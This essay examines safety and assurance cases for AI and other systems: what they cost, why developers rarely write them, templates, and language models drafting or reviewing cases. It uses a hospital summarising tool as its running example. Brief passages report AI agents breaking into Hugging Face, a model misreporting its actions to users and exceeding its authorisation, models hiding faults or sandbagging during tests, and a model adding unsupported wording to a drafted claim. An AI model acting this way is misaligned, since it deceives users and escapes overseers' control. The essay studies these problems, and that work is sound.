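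Greenblatt's reasons have more to do with honesty. If companies can't make a strong case, asking them for one encourages weak arguments from people who have started to think like advocates. Researchers also disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and a report that sets out the evidence can be useful to people on every side. He prefers tests that could produce clear evidence of danger to tests that count only when the result is reassuring.

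A risk report on the hospital's letter tool could state that the tool omitted two allergy warnings in 3,000 letters, that nobody had validated the checking program on version 4, and that doctors sometimes read only the summary. Such a report is valuable, and perhaps franker than a safety case written to win approval. But the ward could keep using the tool, because a report only has to describe unanswered doubts. A safety case would require the hospital to answer them before using the tool.

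Most of the saving comes from that difference. A good report still needs the letters and the pharmacists, and somebody still has to look for dangers. But its author can skip resolving the dangers and arguing that nothing important is missing. That work often takes the most time and expertise, and it is also the work that protects patients.

Policymakers can restore some of the protection by basing the decision on other checks, which could stop a dangerous model without any safety case. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also wants independent tests, with a power for the government to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further.

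Requiring approval moves part of the burden of proof. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers will, or must, hold a model back "when something looks wrong". An offshore company needs approval even when nothing looks wrong. This difference matters for a system that may hide its faults during tests, because nobody may notice a problem until it's too late.

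### Do safety cases work?

A developer could also decline to write safety cases because nobody has shown that they make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept in *Safety Cases* that the evidence of a safety benefit is weak, although all three work at York, where much of the method originated.

Little serious research appears to exist on whether a safety case is a better use of money and effort than other safety work. A review for NASA by Rinehart and colleagues collected seven claims made for assurance cases, including that they organise information better and make certification more efficient. The review relied on published literature, which contained few systematic tests, and on interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience. Accounts of successful projects that used safety cases are also weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same projects would have gone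 without them.

The most developed alternative to assurance cases is a detailed technical standard for each type of system, which tells engineers what to do and lets inspectors check that they did it. Buhl and colleagues concede that such rules are easier to enforce and cheaper to follow, but object that they are less flexible, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes within months.

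Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Hardly anyone has measured the value of most other safety activities, because accidents are rare and no company will pay to do the same project twice under two regimes. But they reject the idea that a safety case might have no effect, because it at least costs money, which probably comes from some other safety activity.

They also think that researchers have asked the wrong kind of question. "Hospitals with safety cases omit fewer allergy warnings" doesn't explain how a safety case would reduce omissions. A more useful theory would describe the steps. For example, writing the case leads a pharmacist to notice that the last check used version 3, the hospital repeats the check and finds a fault, and the supplier corrects it. A researcher can look for each step and see which one doesn't happen. Perhaps authors find the faults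 but managers ignore them, or perhaps authors only look hard when they expect a strict reviewer.

Habli and colleagues give an example of a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software: an explicit safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the dangers better, and then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues hypothesise that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but would reduce incidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They add that too much formal notation could spoil the benefit by making the argument harder to discuss.

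If that hypothesis is right, frontier AI should gain more from rigorous assurance cases than most fields, because so much about it is new. But that novelty also increases the work required. Habli and colleagues describe a model from British defence standards in which an unfamiliar problem with an unfamiliar solution calls for the most extensive argument and evidence, and the most independence.

Weak evidence of benefit is a fair reason for a company to hesitate, but it does not explain the pattern of adoption very well. Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters, without waiting for controlled studies. OpenAI introduced its own in 2026, even though the evidence that Habli and colleagues found missing was still missing.

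### Law, secrecy and competition

The pressure on OpenAI did change in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI says its stronger safeguards and training requirements date from that incident. ITPro reports that OpenAI connects the new outside assessments with its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The number of people who can write safety cases is unlikely to have grown much between July and November, which suggests that a lack of motive limited adoption more than a lack of skill did, at least for the early kind of case. This inference is uncertain because the models also became more capable in those months, which made the need for safety cases more obvious and may have made them easier to draft.

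Developers already have some legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. Its processes for assessing and reducing severe risks apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. Neither law requires a company to persuade the regulator before it can operate, as the offshore rules do.

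National legislation in the United States had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though that could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements, and it supports a Californian bill on standards for AI auditors. The lack of a legal duty to write safety cases is probably a large part of why they have been rare, but it can't be the only reason, because OpenAI has started to write them without one.

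Commercial secrecy limits adoption less than people often assume. A full safety case might reveal how a company trains its models or where its defences are weakest, but the company can still write one without publishing it. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators show that a company can let outsiders see sensitive material while keeping it from the public. Secrecy does, however, make the method harder for newcomers to learn.

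Lawyers may worry more about candour than about trade secrets. A rigorous case lists its unresolved doubts, and a plaintiff could use that list against the company. thezvi recounts that when Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, he cited OpenAI's own admission that it does not fully know how its product works. California has also sued OpenAI. Under Amodei's proposal, companies that follow the new safety rules would remain liable for the harm they cause. That may be just, but it gives their lawyers a reason to prefer a vaguer document. A risk report creates the same legal risk, so this concern can't explain why a company would choose a report over a case.

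Paying a few people to write an assurance case costs a frontier developer very little, but it can lose customers if a model is delayed. In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI points to the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September, and calls for common standards so that developers can be careful without falling behind rivals. Greenblatt expects that a company unable to make a high-assurance case would continue anyway, because a pause of several years would end its position at the frontier. He also thinks that a company more responsible than its rivals may do more good by continuing to compete.

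OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted short delays, which makes it harder to believe that a developer could not spare three months for a document it really wanted. This doesn't refute Greenblatt, who was writing about pauses that might last for years.

### Problems that more writing would not solve

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went beyond what they had authorised. A skilled author could have described both faults clearly in a safety case, but that would not have fixed them.

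If a developer can't support the claim that a model stays within its authority, that is a reason to hold the model back. An unfinished safety case may therefore mean that the method has worked. This makes it harder to measure adoption by counting completed cases, because a developer with dangerous models and high standards would complete very few.

Assurance cases face two shortages of expertise. Some skills exist but are rare, such as constructing a sound argument or spotting a misleading test, and companies can train people in them or pay them more. Other knowledge does not exist yet, so companies cannot hire people who have it. For example, nobody can currently prove that a very capable model will behave the same way outside a test as it did inside one. OpenAI's doubts about matching the rigour of aviation concern this second shortage.

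A rudimentary assurance case for a present system takes considerable labour and skill, but a large developer can supply both. These demands limit adoption mainly when the developer has little reason to make a case. A small company that builds a product on somebody else's model has fewer people to spare, and the same demands may be enough to stop it. For a high-assurance case about a far more capable system, the missing science seems to be a greater obstacle than time or expertise.

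### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, so asking developers why they have no safety case is unlikely to help much. They would have a strong incentive to mention the difficulty of the work before the risk of losing customers. But each explanation predicts something outsiders could check.

| Possible main limit | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
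|---|---|---|
| Time and expertise | Developers that gain trained authors soon produce more and better cases | Developers with plenty of authors still write none |
| No legal duty | Adequate cases appear soon after a law requires them | Developers under a duty submit cases that reviewers keep rejecting |
| Unproven benefit | Developers drop the method after disappointing trials, or adopt it after good ones | Adoption rises or falls without any new results |
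| Secrecy | Auditors with full access find complete cases that the public never sees | Auditors find only scattered documents |
| Competition | Developers accept the duty once their rivals accept it too | A developer with a comfortable lead still refuses |
| Unsolved safety problems | Authors finish the argument but can't support particular claims | Well-supported cases exist, and only the final writing is missing |

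OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors access to the documentation for each training run, which could soon settle part of this question. An auditor could report, without revealing any secrets, how many claims a case contains, how many have adequate support, and what the unsupported ones lack. The report could then distinguish claims that nobody had time to write up from claims that no known test can establish.

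A record of what caused each delay would also be useful, because knowing that safety cases slow a company down is not enough to tell what kind of help it needs. In a hypothetical example, a release slips by 40 workdays, of which 22 went to correcting the model, 11 to repeating tests, 5 to waiting for reviewers and 2 to writing. Software that halved the writing time would bring the release forward by one day. If writing had instead taken 25 days, the same software would save 12.5.

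To find out whether assurance cases are worth the effort, researchers would have to watch how developers use them. Habli and colleagues regard case studies in real organisations as more practical than experiments. A researcher might follow a developer through two or three training runs and ask its leaders beforehand which result would make them stop. If a case then fails and the company goes ahead with the run anyway, its problem was not a lack of expertise in writing cases.

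## Do shared templates reduce the work?

Much of the argument in the hospital's case would apply to any hospital that buys a similar tool, and a template would let the next author reuse it. A template is an outline of a whole assurance case, with gaps to fill for a particular system. A pattern is a smaller piece of argument that addresses one recurring problem, such as how to show that a new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues think AI developers need templates and patterns because models change too quickly for experts to write every case from scratch, and because teams with no formal experience of safety cases often have to write them.

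Patterns are easy to find, but their descriptions vary in quality. Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017), in *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, examined 31 sources and chose 45 patterns that suit more than one industry. The best descriptions explain what a pattern is for, when it applies and what follows from using it. Others offer little more than a diagram, so the person writing the assurance case has to work out when the pattern applies.

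### How to fill in a template

Suppose a second hospital buys a tool that summarizes letters about patients who are waiting for surgery. If a letter mentions a blood-thinning drug and the summary omits it, the patient could bleed dangerously during the operation. The first hospital offers its allergy case as a template, with this top claim:

> {Tool and version} omits {type of warning} in at most {limit} of {type of letter}.

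The three subclaims and the side claim have similar gaps. The second hospital then has five things to do.

1. Choose the template. It suits a tool whose main danger is leaving something out. If the surgeons worried more about invented drugs, the template would have them counting the wrong errors.

2. Check that its assumptions hold. The first hospital excluded handwritten letters. If the second receives many of them, it has to keep them away from the tool or add an argument about how well the software reads handwriting.

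3. Replace the placeholders. Names and version numbers take minutes. The limit is also only a few characters long, but 1 in 10,000 means about 133 workdays of reading by hand, while 1 in 1,000 means 13. Somebody who understands the risks of surgery has to choose it, because the first hospital's figure was about allergies.

4. Attach evidence. The hospital needs its own letters, its own test log and its own check of the checking program. The first hospital's results describe different software and a different kind of warning.

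5. Add defeaters peculiar to the system. A letter might ask the patient to stop taking warfarin five days before surgery, and the summary might say "warfarin stopped". The summary names the drug, so the test counts no omission, but the surgeon may believe that the patient has already stopped. Nobody who wrote the allergy template had a reason to think of this.

| Work | What the template saves |
|---|---|
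| Splitting the top claim into subclaims | Most of it |
| Agreeing on terms | Some of it |
| Listing doubts | The common ones only |
| Learning how the system works and how it can fail | Very little |
| Testing | Very little, unless the hospitals also share test methods or software |
| Reviewing | Some of the reading, but the reviewer also has to check that the template fits |

The value of a template therefore depends on how much of the total work is writing. Suppose the second hospital would need ten days to write its case from scratch, and the template halves that. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the template saves 5 of 143 days, or about 3%. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it saves 5 of 23 days, or about 22%.

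### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, which has to hold even if the model has no safeguards.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also cover dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, which Goemans and colleagues leave out. They set no numerical limit for "unacceptable" risk because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to one.

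Goemans and colleagues first separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones. For new kinds, the developer relies on monitoring and a quick shutdown, the part of the template that Barrett and colleagues used in their confidence calculations. For familiar kinds, the developer writes risk models, each specifying an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest scenarios. If the AI model can't help with those, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely to be dangerous in the others. This inference is weaker if the tasks that are hard for AI models differ from those that are hard for people.

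Testers can't attack a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks that are safe to run and should predict success in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The developer then has to show that the model does not raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To know which score marks that level, the developer needs to find out how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search.

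In some tests, volunteers attempt the exercises with the model's help, which is informative but expensive. In others, the model attempts them as an agent with little or no human help, because a criminal with technical skills could build such an agent. The developer also has to argue that the testers drew out everything the model can do. The testers should try better instructions, extra tools and further training until the improvements tail off, and look for signs of sandbagging.

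Goemans and colleagues work through only one path of this argument. A real case with six risk models, two sets of exercises for each and two ways of running them would need 24 rounds of testing, each with its own argument that the testers tried hard enough. The template would help the developer plan these tests, but somebody would still have to run them.

Users also have to finish some of the reasoning themselves. Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons an ability would be missed. They name several defeaters, including secret attack methods that only governments know about and a developer's reluctance to withdraw a profitable model. They suggest answers to some and leave others open.

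They acknowledge five gaps:

- Developers lack detailed tests for particular risk models, and volunteers in an experiment may not behave like determined criminals.
- Nobody has a systematic way to rank and answer the defeaters.
- The template covers attackers who become more skilled, but not those who launch many more attacks, or an AI system that attacks on its own.
- Each claim is simply true or false, with no level of confidence.
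- Nobody can tell when the list of risk models is complete, which may be the central difficulty of safety cases for frontier AI.

The template is a proof of concept, and AI progress has already limited its use. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer of models comparable to OpenAI's could hardly use the template's main argument, that the models are unable to do harm. The developer could keep the risk models and many of the tests, but it would need a different main argument, for example that its safeguards work.

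### Sketches with the details filled in

An author can also start from a sketch, which describes an imaginary or partly imaginary system in detail. In *Safety cases at AISI*, Britain's AI Security Institute planned to publish sketches for AI systems more advanced than those of the time. Its researchers expected to guess many of the details. They wanted both sketches and templates because they thought readers would find flaws more easily in a detailed sketch than in a general argument, but a template would apply to more systems.

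The 2024 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a model that anyone with a free online account can use. It includes a margin for how much more capable the model is expected to become over a year through better instructions and supporting software. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Another developer could copy this rule, but would need its own forecast to set the margin.

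### A library for many kinds of AI

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 papers and found that at most a tenth connect claims to monitoring and decisions after release. Their library is meant to make authors supply such details.

The templates divide claims into three types. An assertion-based claim states that a system is safe, or at least as safe as another. A constrained claim applies only under stated conditions, such as when the letters are typed in English. A capability-limited claim states that the system cannot do something, because of either outside controls or the model's own behavior. The templates also sort arguments into six groups, shown here with examples for the letter tool.

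| Argument | How it supports safety | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection work | If the software misses a warning, a pharmacist's check should catch it |
| Comparative | The system does no worse than another | The tool omits no more warnings than the staff who used to write the summaries |
| Risk-based | The risk is below a limit, or the developer followed a risk framework | The tool omits at most 1 warning in 10,000 |
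| Causal | The developer found and removed the cause of a failure | The supplier worked out why the tool dropped warnings from tables, and fixed it |
| Capability-oriented | The system cannot do the harm | The tool cannot change a prescription |
| Normative | The developer met a recognised standard | The supplier followed the health service's rules for software |

The library's seven kinds of evidence are tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from daily use, and studies of a model's internal workings. The categories can overlap, so two authors may label the same argument differently, but this matters little if the list helps them notice a kind of evidence they had forgotten.

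The four patterns combine these parts for common problems in AI:

- Discovery-driven evaluation is for systems whose abilities come to light only in testing. The author limits where the system may operate, explains each new hazard and its remedy, and shows that the remaining risk is below a limit.
- Marginal risk without ground truth is for tasks with no agreed right answer. The author argues that the system is at least as safe as an accepted alternative.
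- Continuous evolution is for systems that change. After each update, the author compares the new version with the old one and checks live measurements against limits set in advance.
- Threshold comparator is for systems that have to meet several limits. The author explains how to combine them and which takes priority if they conflict.

Lee and colleagues require every author who uses the library to state any threshold or system used for comparison, the standard the evidence must meet, and the events that call for a new check.

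### Trying a pattern on government tenders

Lee and colleagues tried the marginal-risk pattern on a pilot system for judging companies' bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently. The pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules. Since no bid has a definitively correct score, the team claimed only that a person and the AI together were at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

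They compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic bids. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the pairs of one person and the AI 2.8% of the time. The team had set 5% as the largest acceptable difference between the two rates, but then compared the 2.8% rate itself with that limit. The difference is actually −0.2 percentage points. If each bid counts as simply consistent or inconsistent, and the two sets of results are independent, its margin of error at 95% confidence is about

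$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.030\times0.970}{200}+\frac{0.028\times0.972}{200}}\approx 3.3\text{ percentage points}.$$

The inconsistency rate could therefore plausibly have doubled, from 3% to about 6%. The system would still pass, because an allowance of 5 points would let the rate reach 8%. The pattern ensured that the team stated a limit, but not that the limit was sensible.

Agreement is also a limited measure of quality. If the human reviewers favour well-known companies and the AI does too, they will agree more often and the bias will remain. Lee and colleagues say they measured fairness as well, but they give figures only for inconsistency. Their pattern also includes adversarial or cooperative games to uncover hidden faults, but they report no results from these games. Their conclusion that the government can safely adopt the system is stronger than this evidence supports. They did not measure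 how long the case took to write or whether the pattern saved any time.

### Has anyone measured the hours saved?

In *A Practical Approach to develop assurance case*, Yamamoto, Morisaki and Atsumi (2017) timed a tool they had built, which applies a fixed set of patterns to a description of a system. The tool makes a claim for each component and each connection, then divides these claims by quality and by risk. Producing a case with 483 elements took 275 minutes by hand and 47 minutes with the tool, which was nearly six times as fast. Describing the system and its risks in a format the tool could read took 28 of those 47 minutes.

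We can infer little about rigorous cases from this result, because even the work by hand was very fast. It produced about 105 elements an hour, while work on the collider case averaged 5.5 a workday. The case covered a diagram of the tool's own structure, and the patterns already determined most of the claims, so the experiment mainly measured how long it takes to write out a known scheme. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system.

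In another of their experiments, an undergraduate spent 23 hours applying a fixed outline to part of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The outline required a piece of code as evidence that the software handled each kind of input safely. The student found code for 10 of the 11 places in the outline, and the empty one corresponded to a real security flaw. That is a good reason to use an outline, but the experiment doesn't show whether the outline saved time, because nobody timed a search for the flaw without one.

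Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz also found gaps when they added patterns to an existing case of about 750 elements for a pump that delivers pain relief. One pattern needed definitions of the pump's intended use and environment, which the original case did not state. They showed that people can fit patterns into a large case, but did not measure the effort this takes.

There is equally little research with beginners. Yamamoto and Matsuno (2013), in *An evaluation of argument patterns to reduce pitfalls of applying assurance case*, proposed patterns to reduce mistakes Japanese engineers tend to make, and applied them to a system for managing network devices. *An Evaluation of Argument Patterns Based on Data Flow* describes a similar trial on a smart card system. For *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017), master's students used an early version of a pattern in coursework, and the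 researchers left an experiment with professionals for later.

Templates probably save some time in writing a case, but no published study appears to have measured how many hours they save on a realistic one, or to have compared beginners with and without a pattern in a controlled experiment. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of two decades of work on patterns, found a lack of research even on how patterns improve claims about safety.

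### Filling boxes without thinking

The main objection to templates is that people can fill in every box without thinking about their system. Yamamoto and colleagues saw something similar when 14 graduate students wrote cases for the heating control of an electric kettle. Many of the students listed plenty of risks but no countermeasures. The researchers don't say that the students used a template, but one with a box for each risk could easily produce the same result.

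A standard form can also expose such gaps. Two reviewers first read the kettle cases as usual, then redrew them as diagrams that link each risk to a countermeasure and its evidence. They found about 3.1 problems per case by ordinary reading and 9.8 with the diagrams. The second figure drops to about 7.6 without double counting, because isolated elements counted as both irrelevant and untraceable. The reviewers had also already read the cases once, so the diagrams probably explain only part of the increase.

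A mistake in a shared template is more worrying than one author's carelessness, because every hospital that copies the template can repeat it. If 40 hospitals write their own cases, and each has an independent 10% chance of overlooking a certain danger, four will overlook it on average, and the others can warn them. If all 40 instead copy a template with only a 5% chance of omitting that danger, the average falls to two, but there is a 5% chance that every hospital overlooks it and none can warn the others.

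Defenders of templates propose safeguards. Burr and Leslie would reuse arguments that have survived critical scrutiny, and they tell authors to check that a pattern is appropriate because most patterns have important limits. They also value patterns as prompts for discussion early in a project, when a team can still change its plans. The AI Security Institute wanted people to look for weaknesses in its safety case sketches. It was unsure how much structure safety cases for AI should have, since the most important details will depend on scientific debate about experiments.

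Chowdhury (2021), in *Assurance Case Templates*, offers criteria for checking the result. He treats a template as a complete case for a family of similar products, and derives it from the safety or security standard that they have to meet. His five criteria for the structure of a case are correct notation, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency. Another seven concern its content:

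- a convincing basis for the case
- rigorous argument
- a good hazard analysis
- an argument for completeness
- the treatment of repeated arguments
- whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable
- confidence in the case

Chowdhury designed these criteria for assurance cases in general, but a template's owner could fill it in for a trial system and apply the criteria to the completed case. A good template can provide most of the structure, but much of the content, especially the hazard analysis, depends on what each author learns about the system.

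The second hospital could therefore ask its surgeons and ward staff to list the dangers before they see the template. If they list one that the template lacks, such as the misleading "warfarin stopped", they should find out whether the danger is specific to their hospital. If it isn't, every hospital that has used the template needs to know about it.

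## What can software and language models take over?

Even with a shared template, each hospital must fill in the gaps, check the result and keep it current. Software can take over part of that work. Editing tools store and draw a case, and other programs link its claims to test data or check its structure. Most of the recent research concerns language models, which can draft arguments, propose defeaters and review finished cases.

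### Editors, links and automatic checks

Specialists usually write a large case in a dedicated editor. Adelard, which developed CAE, makes an editor called ASCE. Critical Systems Labs makes one called Socrates, which its engineers used for the collider case. An editor typically keeps labels consistent, redraws the diagram when an author moves a branch, and lets several people work on the same case. These features save clerical time, but the author still has to decide where each branch belongs.

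SmartGSN, the online editor that Odu and colleagues built, also uses language models. The user supplies a pattern and facts about the system, GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo fills in the pattern, and the user corrects the draft. The editor can also turn structured text into a GSN diagram and detect which known pattern a case follows. Odu and colleagues tested the detection on five published cases of roughly two dozen elements each and report that it worked well. Knowing the pattern helps a reader follow the argument, but a case can follow a pattern and still rest on poor evidence.

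A much simpler feature could have helped the first hospital more. If its editor stored a version number with every document, a few lines of ordinary code could have raised the defeater. The pharmacists' validation report belongs to version 3 and the wards use version 4, so the editor would mark the claim about the checking program as unsupported. But somebody would have to enter the version numbers and decide that a change of version matters for this claim. The editor also couldn't detect that doctors had stopped opening the original letters unless the hospital measured how often they opened them.

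Conventional software is good at checking structure too. If a case is stored in a structured format, a program can find all duplicate labels, unsupported claims, circular arguments and unused evidence. Language models are less reliable at this. When Yu and colleagues had four models look for duplicate labels in published cases, the models consistently found at least half, but not all.

Checking the logic is harder, because a program needs the claims in a form it can reason about. The Synthesis Assistant, a research tool for ASCE, takes a top claim, a description of the system's parts, the available evidence and general rules for splitting claims, and builds an argument that follows from the rules. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, suggests that reviewers could then concentrate on whether the rules are valid and apply to this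 system, rather than on the rest, which he calls "knitting". He expects the benefit to grow with the size of the case, but says experiments are needed to test this. Trusta, a tool by Chen, Deng and Du, also combines formal checks with language models, and the evidence that it streamlines the work comes from its own developers.

Bloomfield also tested whether a language model could translate claims into logic. Gemini Pro turned 285 claims from real safety cases into short statements with a subject, a verb and an object, and then turned them back into English. The new English versions directly matched 101 of the original claims and kept the meaning of another 148. The meaning of the other 36, or 13%, had changed or disappeared. In a case with 146 claims, like the collider's, the same rate would mean about 18 such errors.

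Most of the damage came from lost detail. For the hospital, "the tool omits few warnings from typed English letters" might become "the tool omits few warnings". A program could then prove the shorter claim, which is false for handwritten letters. Translating back into English exposes many such errors, but not all. If a heading mentions only a "threat assessment" and the model wrongly adds that the assessment is adequate, the translation back will repeat the error. Somebody still has to compare the translation with the original claim.

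### Can a language model draft the case?

The most recent drafting experiment concerns security. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to document how they meet its security requirements. Catalink, a small company, makes a wildfire monitor with sensors and a camera. The law lets the company assess the monitor on its own, but its staff have to work out which of their scattered documents count as evidence.

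In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) gave this job to Qwen3-Coder-30B, a language model they ran on local computers to keep confidential documents private. The model received one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It searched Catalink's documents, refined its searches based on what it found, and wrote a case in CAE. The team generated 70 cases this way, covering seven requirements.

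The cases contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307, or 86%, cited a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as a useful sign of missing documentation, but the model may instead have failed to cite an existing document or required unnecessary evidence. The researchers say the 86% doesn't measure whether the evidence is correct or the cases are valid.

They also trained a smaller language model to check the reasoning automatically, using pairs of statements from the generated cases to teach it to judge whether one statement supports another. It correctly classified 21 of 24 pairs (88%) from an independent auditor's records, but with so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. The wildfire monitor's product owner, a co-author of the paper, reviewed a sample of the same model's judgements and called only about 42% technically correct, although "unsure"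 was also a possible answer.

Earlier experiments with filling in patterns had similar results. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports that Odu and colleagues compared generated cases with existing ones and found the generated cases "relatively good", but not good enough to certify a critical system without human help.

### An error that reads well

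Suppose the first hospital's pharmacists repeat their check on version 4, and the hospital then asks a language model to draft the part of the case about the checking program. The model might write the following (an invented example):

> Claim: The checking program reliably catches omitted allergy warnings in version 4's summaries.
>
> Argument: Two independent experts confirmed the program's verdicts on a representative sample.
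>
> Evidence: The pharmacists' validation report records agreement on all 500 summaries.

The report exists, and the figure and version are correct, but none of the 500 summaries omitted a warning. A program that always output "no omission" would also have agreed with the pharmacists on all 500, so the perfect agreement is not evidence that the program catches omissions.

The report is decent evidence that the program seldom raises false alarms, but the draft makes a different claim. To support that claim, the pharmacists would need summaries with warnings missing.

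The word "representative" is a second problem. If the pharmacists took the 500 most recent letters, nothing in their report justifies the word. The model may have added it because it often appears in sentences about samples.

A structural check would pass this fragment, and a citation count would score it as fully supported. A reviewer could find the main fault in a minute by asking how many omissions the sample contained. Another language model might well find it the same way, which is why many researchers would rather use models to review assurance cases than to write them.

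### Can language models find defeaters?

In an early study of models as critics, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about Eliminative Argumentation, the notation of the collider case. Eight were about its structure, seven were about its meaning, and seven asked for small examples, such as a claim and a defeater for it. The study didn't use a real case. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40.

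A good score on such a quiz is weak evidence that a language model can find flaws in a particular pump or train. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) point out in their sceptical review, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, that online manuals contain the answers to questions about notation.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a later, more realistic test by Viger, the collider study's lead author, and his colleagues. They had one of OpenAI's GPT language models propose 171 defeaters for two industrial cases: the 506-node collider case and a 317-node case for a car's adaptive cruise control. For each defeater, the model had to state what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was and why it mattered. Reviewers found that about 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information on all three, while about 5% were irrelevant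 or incoherent beyond repair.

One proposed flaw was that the collider relies entirely on its beam-loss monitors to detect a dangerous loss, so a fault in the monitors could leave it unprotected. Reviewers considered the flaw and its location specific, but the reason generic. A weaker proposal was that the internal workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system were uncertain, but it wasn't tied to any claim in the case.

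Eight practitioners also used the method while working on assurance cases. They added about 32% of the proposed defeaters to their cases and found the proposals quick to review. About 23% of the defeaters in this trial came only from people and about 30% only from the model. The trial is the best evidence so far that a language model can improve a case. But it was small, and adding a defeater shows only that a practitioner found it worth recording, not that it exposed a real danger.

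Judging the proposals is itself a matter of opinion. Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed the scores that two reviewers had given the 171 defeaters, using Cohen's kappa. This measure compares the observed rate of agreement, *p*ₒ, with the rate *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly below 0. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44. Kappa tends to be low when both reviewers give the top score most of the time, as they did here, because agreement by chance is then likely, but they still disagreed on 33 of the 75.

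To reduce the disagreement, Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the defeaters that both reviewers had scored alike. It reproduced human scores fairly well, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84. Such software could sort a long list quickly, but it predicts the scores the reviewers would have given, so it will repeat any blind spot they share. It also rates a defeater partly by how closely its wording resembles the rest of the case. This could count against a doubt about something the case never mentions, such as a patient's allergy to a pump's materials.

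Asking two different models can also widen the search. Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro look for defeaters in a report from HARDENS, a project on software for protecting nuclear reactors. The lists overlapped on concerns such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements, but each also had items the other lacked. Together they contained about 40 different defeaters, and from the overlap Bloomfield estimated a total of roughly 70. He calls this speculation and says the figures are not meaningful in themselves. Models trained on much of the same text tend to miss the same things, so the true total is probably higher. Neither model found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they did find the general type it belongs to.

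### Can they review a finished case?

In November 2025, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published GSN cases. The cases were small, and the largest they considered had 76 elements. Each model reviewed each case for each of the four stages in the GSN standard, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews.

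No agreed set of correct reviews exists for these cases, so two of the researchers worked out scoring guidelines together, and one of them then rated all 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Reviews scored much better when the models received detailed instructions. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, averaged 2.92 when it received only the case and a description of the task, and 1.95 when it also received step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

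The average does not show that a review could be informative without being very useful. For the last stage, in which the reviewer tries to defeat the argument, DeepSeek-R1's reviews with a worked example scored 1.1 for informativeness but a worse 3.0 for usefulness. They explained their points in detail, but many of the points were of little use to the author.

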